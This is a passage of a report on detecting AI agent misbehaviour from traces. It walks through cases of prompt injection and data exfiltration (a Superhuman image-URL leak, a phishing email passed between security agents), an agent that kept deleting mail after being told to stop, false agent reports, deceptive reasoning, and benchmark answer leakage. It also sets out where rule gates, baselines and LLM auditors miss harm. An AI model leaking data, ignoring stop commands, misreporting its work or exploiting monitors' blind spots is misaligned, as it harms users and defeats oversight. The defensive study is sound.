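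The order alone is weak evidence, because an agent that emails a contract to the client at its user's request produces the same sequence as one that steals data. A reviewer needs to know whether the outgoing message contains the sensitive data, whether the recipient is allowed to see it, and whether the task called for sending it. The trace therefore has to include a sensitivity label on each result the agent reads, the arguments of the outgoing call, and a reliable identifier for the recipient.

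An agent can easily send data to the wrong recipient, as the startup chief executive Shane Mac discovered. Mint reports that he had one agent with access to his bank accounts and another linked to his company's Slack. An employee told him that a team message contained his account balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring charges. Mac concluded that the agent had mixed up chat groups with similar names. Its read-only access to the bank did not prevent the leak, because it needed only to read the balances and post them elsewhere. A rule that looked for recipients outside his company would have missed the leak, since the message went to his own staff. The sensitivity label would have to state who may see the data, in this case Mac alone. The trace should also identify each chat by its system identifier, because the agent confused the display names.

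An agent can also leak data without making any call that looks like sending. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email program. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions planted in one message caused the assistant to submit the content of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google Form. The program allowed images to load from docs.google.com, and Google Forms on that site store data included in a web address. Loading an "image" from an address that contained the stolen text therefore submitted the text to the form.

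A log of tool calls might contain nothing suspicious in such a run, because the assistant only had to write a reply with an image in it, and the email program made the outside request. To detect the leak, the trace has to include the web addresses in the agent's output or the network requests that follow. A list of trusted sites would not help much, since the program already trusted the site that received the data. Ordinary newsletter images also load from outside addresses, often with long codes for tracking readers, so a reviewer has to compare the address with the content of the mailbox.

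### Instructions from a web page or message

Notebookcheck reports that the security company Zenity calls cases like the mailbox run "Intent Collision", where an assistant treats outside text as part of its user's request. In the trace, the call's source is outside the user's conversation with the agent, and the user's request doesn't explain the call.

A reviewer can look for details in the call that appear in the outside text but not in the request, such as the recipient's name in the mailbox run. A match gives the reviewer a lead to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the outside text caused the call.

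The link is harder to find when several agents pass work along. Zhang and colleagues simulate a company's security team made up of agents. An attacker sends a phishing email with embedded instructions, supposedly from a "trusted relay". The instructions are meant to make the triage agent, which sorts incoming alerts, tell later agents to put the sender on the allow-list and release the email from quarantine. Without monitoring, each agent accepts the output of the one before it, and the team reports the attack as resolved. With monitoring, an auditor model examines the change to the allow-list, traces it to the email and blocks the change before any mail is released.

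The agent that tried to change the allow-list was acting on another agent's output, so the source field has to keep the original sender through every handoff, even when an agent rewrites the text.

Many legitimate actions also depend on outside text. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its website, or to reply to a caterer and confirm the address in the caterer's email. In both cases the user chooses the action and the outside text supplies the details. An action is more suspicious when the outside text introduces it, as when a user asks for a summary and the agent shares a file. This distinction is only a guide, because attackers can also plant false details. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the payment matches the task even if someone has replaced the account number.

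### Repeated attempts and loops

After a refusal, an agent can stop, ask for help or try another way. Trying another way is a possible sign of trouble, particularly if the new attempt would have the same effect by a different route, such as another endpoint, another credential or a reworded message. To detect this, a reviewer needs the refusal, the reason for it and every later call that affects the same resource. If the agent had responded to the refusal of its attempted grant by searching for an administrator's password, an application log might contain one failed call and one file search that seems unrelated.

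A retry after a timeout can look much the same. In Biometric Update's example, the system saves Emily's request, but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent sends an identical request, and the system returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. This is good design, and an alert would waste a reviewer's time. The result field has to distinguish "refused" from "no reply", because recording both as "failed" makes a harmless retry look like an attempt to get around a refusal. The call's arguments also help, since identical arguments suggest a retry and changed ones suggest a workaround. If the agent asks for a different dashboard or a higher level of access, it needs a new confirmation from Emily.

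A user's instruction to stop is also a kind of refusal, though it may never reach the policy software. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes what happened when Summer Yue asked an agent to sort through her inbox. The agent had performed well on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting messages rapidly. It kept going while she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, until she ran to the computer. Yue suspects that the larger inbox had triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. Instructions can get lost in the process.

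To test an explanation like this, an investigator would need to know what was in the model's context before each deletion. If the trace records only when the user sent "stop", the investigator can't tell whether the agent received the command and carried on or never received it. The trace should therefore also record when each message reached the model, when compaction took place, and the condensed text that replaced the original. A few deletions after a stop command don't necessarily mean the agent ignored it, because calls already under way can finish before the command takes effect.

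An agent is in a loop without progress when it repeats calls with nearly the same arguments and the results add nothing new. Counting calls isn't enough to detect this, because an agent that reads a file ten times may be stuck or may be waiting for another program to add to the file. If the content changes between readings, the agent is probably making progress. A log that keeps only operation names, times and statuses couldn't distinguish these two cases, and it doesn't count as recording inputs and results under Wang and colleagues' criteria.

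Repetition can be useful to the user and still cause damage. Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* cites a CNN report about a New York venture capitalist whose agent checked the restaurant booking service Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Resy banned him. A table might have opened up since the previous check, so a detector for pointless repetition might have missed the problem. The rate of calls to each service would have revealed it. An agent that checks once a minute whether a long job has finished can look similar, so a sensible limit depends on how quickly the answer can change and how many requests the service allows.

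### Claims that the record contradicts

Many claims in an agent's report to its user refer to events that the trace should contain. If the agent writes "I have filed your request", a program or a reviewer can check the trace for the call and its result. The trace may support the claim, contradict it or contain nothing relevant. Finding nothing contradicts the claim only if the trace is complete enough that the call would have left an entry.

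The agent's statement has to be checked against the right entry. In Emily's case, an approval in the workflow doesn't mean that she can open the dashboard, because a missing licence or an account restriction may still block her. A reviewer who compared "You now have access" with the approval alone would accept a false statement. Biometric Update recommends that the agent check what her own account can do. If the agent can't check this, it should tell her that the access is unverified.

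The Straits Times reports that a Meta employee who normally received messages from Muse about tides and fishing weather suddenly received two bank balances. He had never connected a bank account and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. Meta said that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made them up. The trace might have shown which explanation was right. If data had leaked between accounts, the balances should appear in something the agent had read before it wrote the message, and the owner field should name another person. If the model had invented them, no earlier entry would contain them. Investigators could not tell a leak from a hallucination if the trace left out the content of results.

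Some false accounts may be deliberate. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a compromised agent presents a command to destroy a data store as routine maintenance, trying to persuade a second agent to carry it out. The monitor can read the compromised agent's reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues note that such an agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent. Its messages could then match its stated reason, so a reviewer would have to compare the story with the command's effect, or with something the agent didn't write, such as the company's maintenance schedule.

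Missing details can make a claim impossible to check. Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor on recorded runs from a public benchmark. The records identified each browser click by an element number and left out the text of the button or link. If an agent reported that it had clicked "Cancel", nobody could tell from such an entry whether it had clicked "Confirm" instead. In two harmful runs, the monitor's first stage skipped the decisive click because the entry didn't show what the agent had clicked.

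Agents also explain their mistakes afterwards, and a reviewer should check these explanations in the same way. According to Mint, when Mac asked his agent about the bank balances on Slack, it replied "That's on me" and said it had chosen the wrong audience. The agent sounded candid but didn't explain how it chose that audience. The chat identifiers in the trace would be better evidence of that.

Many contradictions have ordinary causes. A log entry may arrive after the agent's message, two systems may use different time zones, or an agent may write "about 40 emails" when it sorted 38. The logging software may also have dropped an entry, as SWE-agent's did. Even a real contradiction shows only that the agent's statement was false, because a model that misread a result can produce the same sentence as one that hid it.

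## Detecting with rules and statistical baselines

A program can search traces for these patterns by applying hand-written rules, or by learning what an agent's runs usually look like and flagging those that differ. The simplest versions of both need little enough computation to check every action. More elaborate versions use a language model for some steps.

### Rules on one event and on a sequence

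The office manager's company might use this single-event rule:

```
HOLD  any share_file call
IF    the file has the label "prices"
AND   the recipient is outside the company
AND   approval = none
```

This rule would have held the file share in the mailbox run. It needs only the fields of that one call, so a gateway can apply it before the file is shared. But if the agent pasted the prices into an ordinary email, the rule would not apply, because it covers only one operation and one label.

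A sequence rule can be broader:

```
HOLD  any call that sends data outside the company
IF    the agent has already read outside text in this run
AND   the recipient does not appear in the manager's request
```

To apply the rule, the monitor has to record whether each run contains outside text. It does so when the office agent opens the stranger's message. When the agent then tries to send something to Dana Reyes, the monitor checks whether the request "Summarise my unread mail" names her. It doesn't, so the monitor holds the call. The rule works whether the agent shares the file or pastes its contents. It fails if the agent acts on the planted instruction in a later run, because the record doesn't carry over between runs.

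The sequence rule also causes more false alarms. If the manager writes "Reply to everyone who asked about Friday", the recipients' names appear only in the messages, so the monitor would hold every reply to an outsider. Like the source labels described earlier, the rule can't show that the outside text led to the call.

### Checks on a graph of causes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, try to supply that missing link by treating a trace like a computer program. Programmers use type checkers to find errors such as adding a number to a name. AgentArmor checks secrecy and trust in a similar way, before each tool call runs:

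1. It turns each prompt, tool name, argument and result into a node in a graph. A language model reads the earlier text and decides which parts led to the call and which supplied its arguments.
2. It adds effects that the trace doesn't show, using a registry of tools. For example, copying a code repository also creates a local folder.
3. It gives each node a level of confidentiality (how secret it is) and of integrity (how far it can be trusted). A node with several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.
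4. It checks every link. Secret data may not flow to a less secret destination, and untrusted text may not influence anything that requires trust.

In the mailbox run, the stranger's message would have low integrity. If the language model correctly traced the file share to that message, the share would inherit the low integrity and AgentArmor would stop it. Because the graph separates the choice of tool from the arguments, a policy could allow an address from an outside message but still require the decision to send to come from the manager.

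The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking, with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 41% of the time without a defence and 3% with AgentArmor. When there was no attack, the agent completed 72% of its tasks with AgentArmor and 73% without it. A stricter system, Camel, stopped every attack but reduced completed tasks to 48%. AgentArmor's results depend on the agent's model. It had a true-positive rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 2% with GPT-4o, but 85% and 8% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It is also slow, adding about 21 seconds in the tests, mostly to build the graph.

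AgentArmor detected only 40% of "direct" attacks when the agent used GPT-4o. In one failure, the user told the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions precisely, and the file contained the attacker's command. AgentArmor treated the file as trusted because the user had told the agent to follow its instructions. An operator can forbid the agent to take instructions from files, which stops more attacks but also blocks legitimate tasks.

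AgentArmor probably would not have stopped the Instagram takeovers either, because it guards against planted text and the attackers didn't use any. Its graph would have correctly linked the reset to the user's request, unless the operator had added a rule about ownership.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from past runs instead of relying on handwritten ones. It needs only the order of tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which a gateway can record. One of the test agents recommends hospital departments to patients. From its normal runs, TraceAegis works out which tools must come first and which can run in any order. It then splits each run into small units, so a patient with two complaints produces one unit per referral. A language model summarises similar units as conditions, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

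A new run has to pass both an order check and a condition check. If the agent recommends a department before analysing the symptoms, the run fails the order check. If the agent analyses the symptoms first but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run passes the order check but fails the condition check.

Liu and colleagues built a dataset of 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, the hospital agent and one that handles purchase requests. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 96.3% of the abnormal hospital runs with 96.7% precision. The same model without the learned rules found 77.7%. With a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis found only 71.3% of the abnormal purchase runs. Judging by the published scores, about half the test runs were abnormal, a far higher share than most operators would see.

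In a trial at a technology company, testers altered the sequence of a working agent's calls, for example by making it write its report before verifying the findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it flagged the company's ordinary runs, so the trial provides little evidence of how much work its alerts would create.

Generated rules can also help after a failure. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) automatically generates constraints and checks them step by step to find where a run went wrong. They tested it on 170 runs already known to have failed, so it diagnoses failures more than it detects them.

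### Baselines learned from past runs

To build a learned baseline, a program first turns each run into features, which are measurements it can compare across runs. For the office agent, they might include how often it used each tool, how often a file share came straight after reading a message, and how long the run took. A data-flow feature might count how often text from one call's result reappears in a later call's arguments. The program learns the usual values from past runs and scores each new run by how far it departs from them.

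Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested this on two multi-agent systems, a stock market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They extracted 16 features per run, covering tokens, timing, the path through agents and tools, prompts and model versions. They counted a run as anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once.

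| Method | Training data | Accuracy, stock assistant | Accuracy, writing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | Normal and anomalous runs, with labels | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD, which draws a boundary around normal runs | Normal runs only | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| K-means, which groups similar runs | Runs without labels | 85.3% | 83.0% |

SVDD's result is the most useful in practice, because an operator usually has plenty of normal runs and few labelled failures. But the labels made the test easier. Calling a tool twice made a run anomalous by definition, and the number of tool calls was among the most informative features, so the detectors could partly relearn the labelling rule. On the stock assistant, XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Many of the misses were short runs that took a wrong path without repeating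 anything or producing an error. (Pathak and colleagues give the size of the stock dataset as 4,275 runs, but their class counts add up to 4,725, which is also the product of their 525 user prompts, three system prompts and three models.)

Learned baselines can also help detect sabotage. In their log-analysis survey, Wang and colleagues group Pathak's study with Sanna's *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025). Sanna's detector targets behavioural backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an otherwise normal agent misbehave. It gives one verdict for a whole run, so a reviewer would still have to find the action responsible. The title refers to whether a detector trained on one model's runs also works on another's, a practical problem for any operator who changes models.

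The choice of features can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Detectors that used tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments reached about 0.64, while those that used the text of arguments and responses exceeded 0.89. Most of these attacks changed the content of the calls but left the pattern of calls much the same.

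Zavrak also found that a common way of testing made weak detectors look strong. When runs of the same task appeared in both training and test data, the detector without text scored 0.898 instead of 0.640, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. The remaining scores may still be somewhat high, because all the attacked runs in the main dataset targeted one model while the normal runs came from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise that model's style.

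### A score worked by hand

Suppose a support assistant's last eight ordinary runs used 3, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 10 tool calls. The mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 4 and 16, which average 4, so the standard deviation is 2. A run with 14 calls has a z-score of (14 − 6)/2 = 4, so it is four standard deviations above the mean.

To combine several features into one score, a program can take the root mean square of their z-scores:

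$$D = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_d^2}{d}}$$

where *d* is the number of features. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, apply this formula to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, but it works equally well on counts and times. The table applies it to three invented runs, with z-scores in brackets.

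| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Agent stuck in a loop | Owner who mistypes a code | Thief who changes the email address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6 | 2 | 14 (4) | 8 (1) | 5 (−0.5) |
| Seconds | 50 | 10 | 90 (4) | 70 (2) | 45 (−0.5) |
| Different tools | 3 | 1 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 3 (0) |
| **Score *D*** | | | **3.3** | **1.4** | **0.4** |

For the stuck agent, the squares are 16, 16 and 1. They average 11, and the square root of 11 is about 3.3.

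The operator also needs a threshold. Naagarajan and Streif set theirs to flag a chosen share of known-good runs, 10% in their main tests. If that gives a threshold of 2 here, the program flags the stuck agent's run but not the thief's or the honest owner's. The thief's run looks more normal than the owner's because the thief has done this before and makes no mistakes.

Adding the order of calls to the features wouldn't help much. The assistant looks up the account, sends a code, checks it and changes the address in the same order whether the owner or an attacker is asking. The takeover differs in its missing proof of ownership, which none of these features measure. An engineer could add a feature that compares the new address with the registered one, but would first have to recognise that the comparison matters, and could then write a rule instead. Even with that feature, the baseline might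 classify a mismatch as normal if many locked-out owners also ask for codes to be sent to new addresses.

Many takeovers are easier to detect than one. If thousands of people misuse the same service within a few weeks, comparing daily resets with a baseline may reveal the increase even though each run looks ordinary.

### Finding loops

Loops are better suited to statistical detection because repetition is visible in a run. But it is hard to tell a stuck agent from one that repeats a call for good reason.

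George, Ray and colleagues (2025) use two checks in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*. Their program first lists a run's operations in time order, which they call the call stack, and counts how often each sequence of three or more operations recurs. It examines further any sequence whose count is more than half a standard deviation above the mean. It then converts each result's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and flags the run if related results are nearly the same.

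They tried this on 1,575 runs of a stock market assistant, of which only 57 contained a loop without progress.

| Check | Precision | Share of bad loops found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences only | 30% | 88% |
| Similar results only | 16% | 91% |
| Both | 62% | 86% |

Together, the checks found about 49 of the 57 bad loops and raised about 30 false alarms. The similarity check alone did badly, partly because it rates tables of share prices as similar even when they belong to different companies. The thresholds were the ones that worked best on these same runs, so results on a new application would probably be somewhat worse.

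Pathak and colleagues' count of cyclic runs looks high next to the 57 bad loops. They counted any repeated call as a cycle, which labelled 1,484 runs of a similar stock assistant as cyclic, nearly a third of its runs. A detector trained on those labels would flag a lot of useful work.

Engineers can find some loops before the agent runs. IAL-Scan, the tool in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), searches an agent's code for paths that can repeat costly operations without an effective limit. A limit on an inner step may not be enough. For example, an agent may stop after ten turns, but a second program that judges its answer may keep restarting it.

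Loop detectors do less well when an agent stops too early. Naagarajan and Streif tested one based on George and colleagues' method on 660 runs of a customer service agent. The agent failed in 596 of them, mostly by stopping too early, and the detector's AUROC was 0.67. An agent that stops early may not repeat anything, so its run can look much like a successful one.

### How long a baseline takes and when it expires

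AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting data for two to four weeks before relying on a baseline. This data includes how often the agent uses each tool, how often it passes a case to a person and how many tasks it completes. AWS gives no evidence for this period, and the number of runs probably matters more than the number of weeks. Naagarajan and Streif couldn't reliably tell two detectors apart with only 21 successful runs to learn from. An agent that handles five requests a week would have about that many runs after a month.

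The runs in a baseline also need to come from the same kind of work. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, transcript length predicted failure fairly well for airline requests (AUROC 0.74) but worse than guessing for retail requests (0.46). Failing airline runs tended to be long, while failing retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A single baseline for both would hide this difference.

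A baseline goes out of date as users and tasks change. AWS warns that a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable agents.

A new model or prompt can change an agent's normal behaviour overnight, and so can a change in whoever the agent is talking to. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer but kept the agent's own model, the AUROC of a detector based on the transcript's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to guessing. A detector based on the agent's activations scored 0.781 before the change and 0.810 after, but an operator who rents a model through a web service usually can't read its activations. Replacing the agent's own model would also change the activations.

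Operators should therefore keep a separate baseline for each version of the model and prompt. Before a release, they can run a fixed set of test tasks through the new version to get a provisional baseline. AWS also advises showing anomalies and updates on the same dashboard, so staff can see whether a burst of alerts began with a release.

An operator could also compare an agent's runs before and after an update, using the method in *Hodoscope* (2026). The method groups similar actions and points a person to those far more common in one set of runs than in another, without any labels for misbehaviour. It revealed that agents on a coding benchmark, Commit0, could recover the correct answers from leftover version history, which had inflated the scores of five models.

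With frequent updates, the program may also learn to treat an attack as normal. A baseline built from the four weeks before Meta discovered the Instagram takeovers would have contained only data recorded during the attack. TraceAegis has a similar weakness, since new runs can add to the relationships it treats as normal but never remove any. An operator who discovers an incident should remove the affected runs and rebuild the baseline.

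### What rules and baselines miss

| Case | Written rule | Learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One email change without proof of ownership | Flags it if the rule compares requester and owner | Usually misses it |
| A takeover supported by false evidence | Misses it if the rule accepts that evidence | Usually misses it |
| A planted instruction to share a file with a regular partner | Flags it if the rule requires approval or tracks outside text | Misses it if such shares are common |
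| Misuse that nobody anticipated | Usually misses it | Flags it if it changes a measured feature |
| A gradual rise in cases passed to staff | Misses it while each case is allowed | Flags it unless updates have absorbed the rise |
| A harmless change after a new release | Ignores it if no rule applies | Often flags it |

Rules depend on the people who write them anticipating the harm and on the logged fields being accurate, while baselines depend on harm being unusual. An operator should therefore write rules first for the few actions that can do serious damage, such as changing who controls an account, and use a baseline to look for problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. Rules work from the first day and keep working while the system learns a new baseline, as long as an update doesn't rename the tools or fields they refer to.

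The order of these checks also matters. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which lightweight statistical detectors pick out unusual sessions and a more expensive analysis examines only those. This saves money, but a takeover that scores 0.4 against a threshold of 2 would not reach the second stage. High-risk actions should go to the second stage even when the session looks ordinary.

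## Detecting with language-model auditors

A fixed rule can't identify the right recipients when the office manager writes "Reply to everyone who asked about Friday". A language-model auditor can search the messages for the people who asked and flag a reply only if it goes to anyone else.

### What an auditor reads and returns

Zhang and colleagues give their auditor four inputs just before an action takes place. For the mailbox run, they might look like this:

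| Input | Entry for the file share |
|---|---|
| Task | "Summarise my unread mail" |
| Pending action | Share supplier-prices with Dana Reyes, Northfield |
| Recent records | The stranger's message, the agent's reasoning and its earlier calls |
| Reason for the audit | A rule about sending data out after reading outside text |

The auditor returns one of three verdicts, BENIGN, SUSPICIOUS or MALICIOUS, with an explanation that cites specific records. Snowflake's detector returns a decision, supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score. Reviewers should look up the cited records, because a model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

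A model can judge whether an action fits a task because it has general knowledge of what tasks involve, even if nobody has written a rule about that task.

That knowledge is much less useful when the request itself is the problem. In the Instagram takeovers, for example, an auditor would also have needed evidence about whether the requester was authorized to make the request.

### A gate in front of the auditor

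Auditing every action is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University measured how much less an operator detects by auditing only some of them. They used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks. The agent has a shell, files, a browser and a chat with simulated coworkers, some of whom press it to do something unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues replayed existing recordings of agents built on four models. Each recording had one label from a program that inspected the final state of the system and another from a language model that judged the trajectory. They kept the 303 runs that the program and the model both labelled safe or both labelled unsafe. This makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the test easier, because it removes runs where the agent tried something unsafe and failed. They used 80 runs for tuning, 74 for validation and 149 for the final test. No task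 in the final test appeared in the other two sets.

The gate applies single-event and sequence rules to each pending action and passes those that match to the auditor. Another language model, the optimiser, revises the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions together:

1. The monitor starts with a general audit prompt and one broad rule, which selects every action that could change something or send information out.
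2. The monitor processes the tuning runs.
3. The optimiser receives the current rules and prompt, figures on how often each rule fired, and examples of missed harmful runs and falsely flagged harmless ones. It proposes new rules and a new prompt.
4. The system keeps the revision only if it improves a score, *J*.

Zhang and colleagues told the optimiser to describe general behaviour and leave out file names and other details of particular failures, so that it wouldn't simply memorise the answers. The score is

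$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} - \lambda\,\frac{C}{C_0}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, *C* is the average number of tokens that auditing uses per run, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is the same figure for the starting configuration. The weight λ was 0.1, so halving the original cost was worth as much as catching another 5% of the harmful runs.

| | Round 0 | Round 5 |
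|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Tokens per run | 34,300 | 15,700 |

For these two rounds, the score works out as

$$J_0 = 0.475 - 0.050 - 0.1 \times \frac{34.3}{34.3} = 0.325$$

$$J_5 = 0.950 - 0.075 - 0.1 \times \frac{15.7}{34.3} \approx 0.829$$

Nearly all of the 0.504 improvement came from better detection. The higher true-positive rate added 0.475 and the lower cost added 0.054, while the extra false alarms subtracted 0.025. In round 2, the system accepted a revision that used slightly more tokens than the previous one because it caught more harmful runs.

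The final test compared the tuned monitor with the untuned one and with auditing every action. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both the auditor and the optimiser. The monitor flagged a run after one MALICIOUS verdict or three SUSPICIOUS ones.

| Configuration | Unsafe runs flagged (of 81) | Safe runs flagged (of 68) | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
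| Untuned gate | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate and prompt | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than full auditing and halved the false alarms, but it caught seven fewer unsafe runs. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an agent that edits drafts, but much less so for one that can hand over someone's account, because a missed unsafe run could do more harm.

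The untuned gate sent the auditor more than four-fifths as many actions as full auditing did, but caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs. The tuned version audited far fewer actions and caught nearly twice as many unsafe runs as the untuned one. Better instructions to the auditor therefore probably account for much of the improvement, though the study can't separate their effect from the gate's because the optimiser changed both together.

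### The runs that only full auditing caught

Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed. (The totals differ by only seven, so the tuned gate must have caught three that full auditing missed.)

In five of the ten, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two were the unlabelled browser clicks described earlier. The other three were a software dependency upgrade and a Python call that weren't on the gate's keyword list, and a final report that no rule covered. An operator could add a rule for each, but the gate would probably still skip other kinds of decisive action.

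In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but gave milder verdicts, or too few SUSPICIOUS ones to flag the run. Three SUSPICIOUS verdicts flag a run, and fewer audits give fewer chances to reach three. When Zhang and colleagues ignored SUSPICIOUS verdicts, full auditing caught 61.7% of unsafe runs and the tuned gate caught 63.0%, so full auditing's advantage depended on accumulating those verdicts. Flags raised this way may also come too late, because the harm may already have happened by the third suspicious action.

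### False alarms on other runs, and refusals

The tuned monitor flagged 4 of 68 safe runs (5.9%) in the final test but 8 of 33 (24.2%) in the validation set. The validation set should have been easier, since 32 of its 51 tasks also appeared in the tuning set, with runs by other models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless runs that repeatedly drew SUSPICIOUS verdicts. Counting those verdicts added two detections and five false alarms on the validation set, but eight detections and one false alarm in the final test. An operator can't assume the lower false-alarm rate will hold for a new kind of work.

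Some detections came from the model provider's safety filter rather than the auditor's judgement. The filter rejected 15 of the 347 audit requests from the tuned gate, mostly for runs that were unsafe. Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as a flag, and 14 of the gate's 59 detections depended on one. If rejections are not counted as flags, the gate's true-positive rate falls from 72.8% to 55.6%, and full auditing's falls from 81.5% to 64.2%. The reduced rates are lower bounds, because auditing stopped at each rejection and a later verdict might have flagged the run anyway.

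In one case, a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently" every few seconds triggered the filter. Rewriting the audit instructions made no difference, but removing that word did. Treating a rejection as a flag is sensible, since software that let the action proceed after a rejection would be least reliable on the most harmful traces. But the operator doesn't control the filter, and the provider could change it and suddenly alter the detection rate. The log should therefore record rejections separately from verdicts.

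### How Google and Snowflake divide the work

Two commercial designs also put a cheaper check first, but they select what to audit differently.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Google Cloud | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Rules applied to a pending action and earlier records | Statistical and small machine-learning models that look for unusual sessions | A lightweight model that screens trajectories |
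| Closer check | An auditor with the task and recent records | Analysis of the session, then of individual tool calls | A reasoning model with added context, such as permissions and roles |
| What it judges | One action, before it runs | Sessions, outside the agent's workflow | Trajectories |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes Google's detector as working in real time, but Google Cloud's documentation describes it as asynchronous and "near real-time". The agent doesn't wait for a result, so a harmful call may finish before the detector flags it. The service requires traces that include prompts and replies, so an agent that records only OpenTelemetry's default fields wouldn't meet this requirement. The documentation gives no detection rates.

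Snowflake's first model reads the trajectory, so it may detect a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking calls that a statistical check would pass. Before that, the software removes access keys and user identities. The system adds permissions and roles only at the second stage. This order works well for reducing false alarms, as in the trial with authorised security testers described earlier, but it helps less when an action looks harmless until someone checks the permissions. Emily, for example, could only submit a request for dashboard access. A screening model without that information might have filtered the run out before it reached the second model.

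### Misses against false alarms

Auditors vary widely in how readily they flag things. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, mostly cheap ones, on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one harmful and one harmless response to the same task or request. It measured each model's miss rate, the share of harmful responses the model fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate (another name for the false-positive rate).

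Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54) and a few models did fairly well on both measures, so the choice of model still matters. Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The table compares a prompt that asked only for a yes-or-no answer with one that also asked for quoted evidence.

| Model | Misses, yes or no | Misses, with quotes | False alarms, yes or no | False alarms, with quotes |
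|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Three of these four models made more baseless accusations when they had to quote their evidence, even though they were instructed to be conservative. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence encourages a model to read too much into text that is easy to quote. The quotes may not be the only cause, because the longer prompt also included instructions to assign categories and severity ratings and to report anything that could degrade safety.

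Detection also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Models most easily detected open violations, such as insecure code, and more often missed cases where a misleading hint had pushed the response towards a wrong answer. The hint's influence may be spread through the reasoning, with no single sentence to quote as evidence.

Training a small model on known misbehaviour made it better at detecting one kind but worse at detecting another. After training on insecure code, a model with 4 billion parameters missed none of it, down from 59%, and raised false alarms on only 3% of secure code. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of solving it, up from 49% before training. After training on all the categories, it still missed 70% of specification gaming.

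Many of these tests use single answers instead of long agent runs, and the models are older than the one in the Purdue study, so the percentages don't apply directly to agent auditing. The warning about specialised training probably still applies, so an operator should test a tuned auditor on kinds of misuse it wasn't trained on.

### Giving the auditor something to compare

An auditor may need information that the trace does not contain. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested whether nine models, acting as monitors, could tell when an assistant had shown a user someone else's data. In each test, a user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The monitor has to decide whether it belongs to that user or to another customer. If both customers have ordinary addresses, the trace looks equally plausible whichever address the assistant gives.

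Xu expresses the limit on any monitor that reads only one trace as

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

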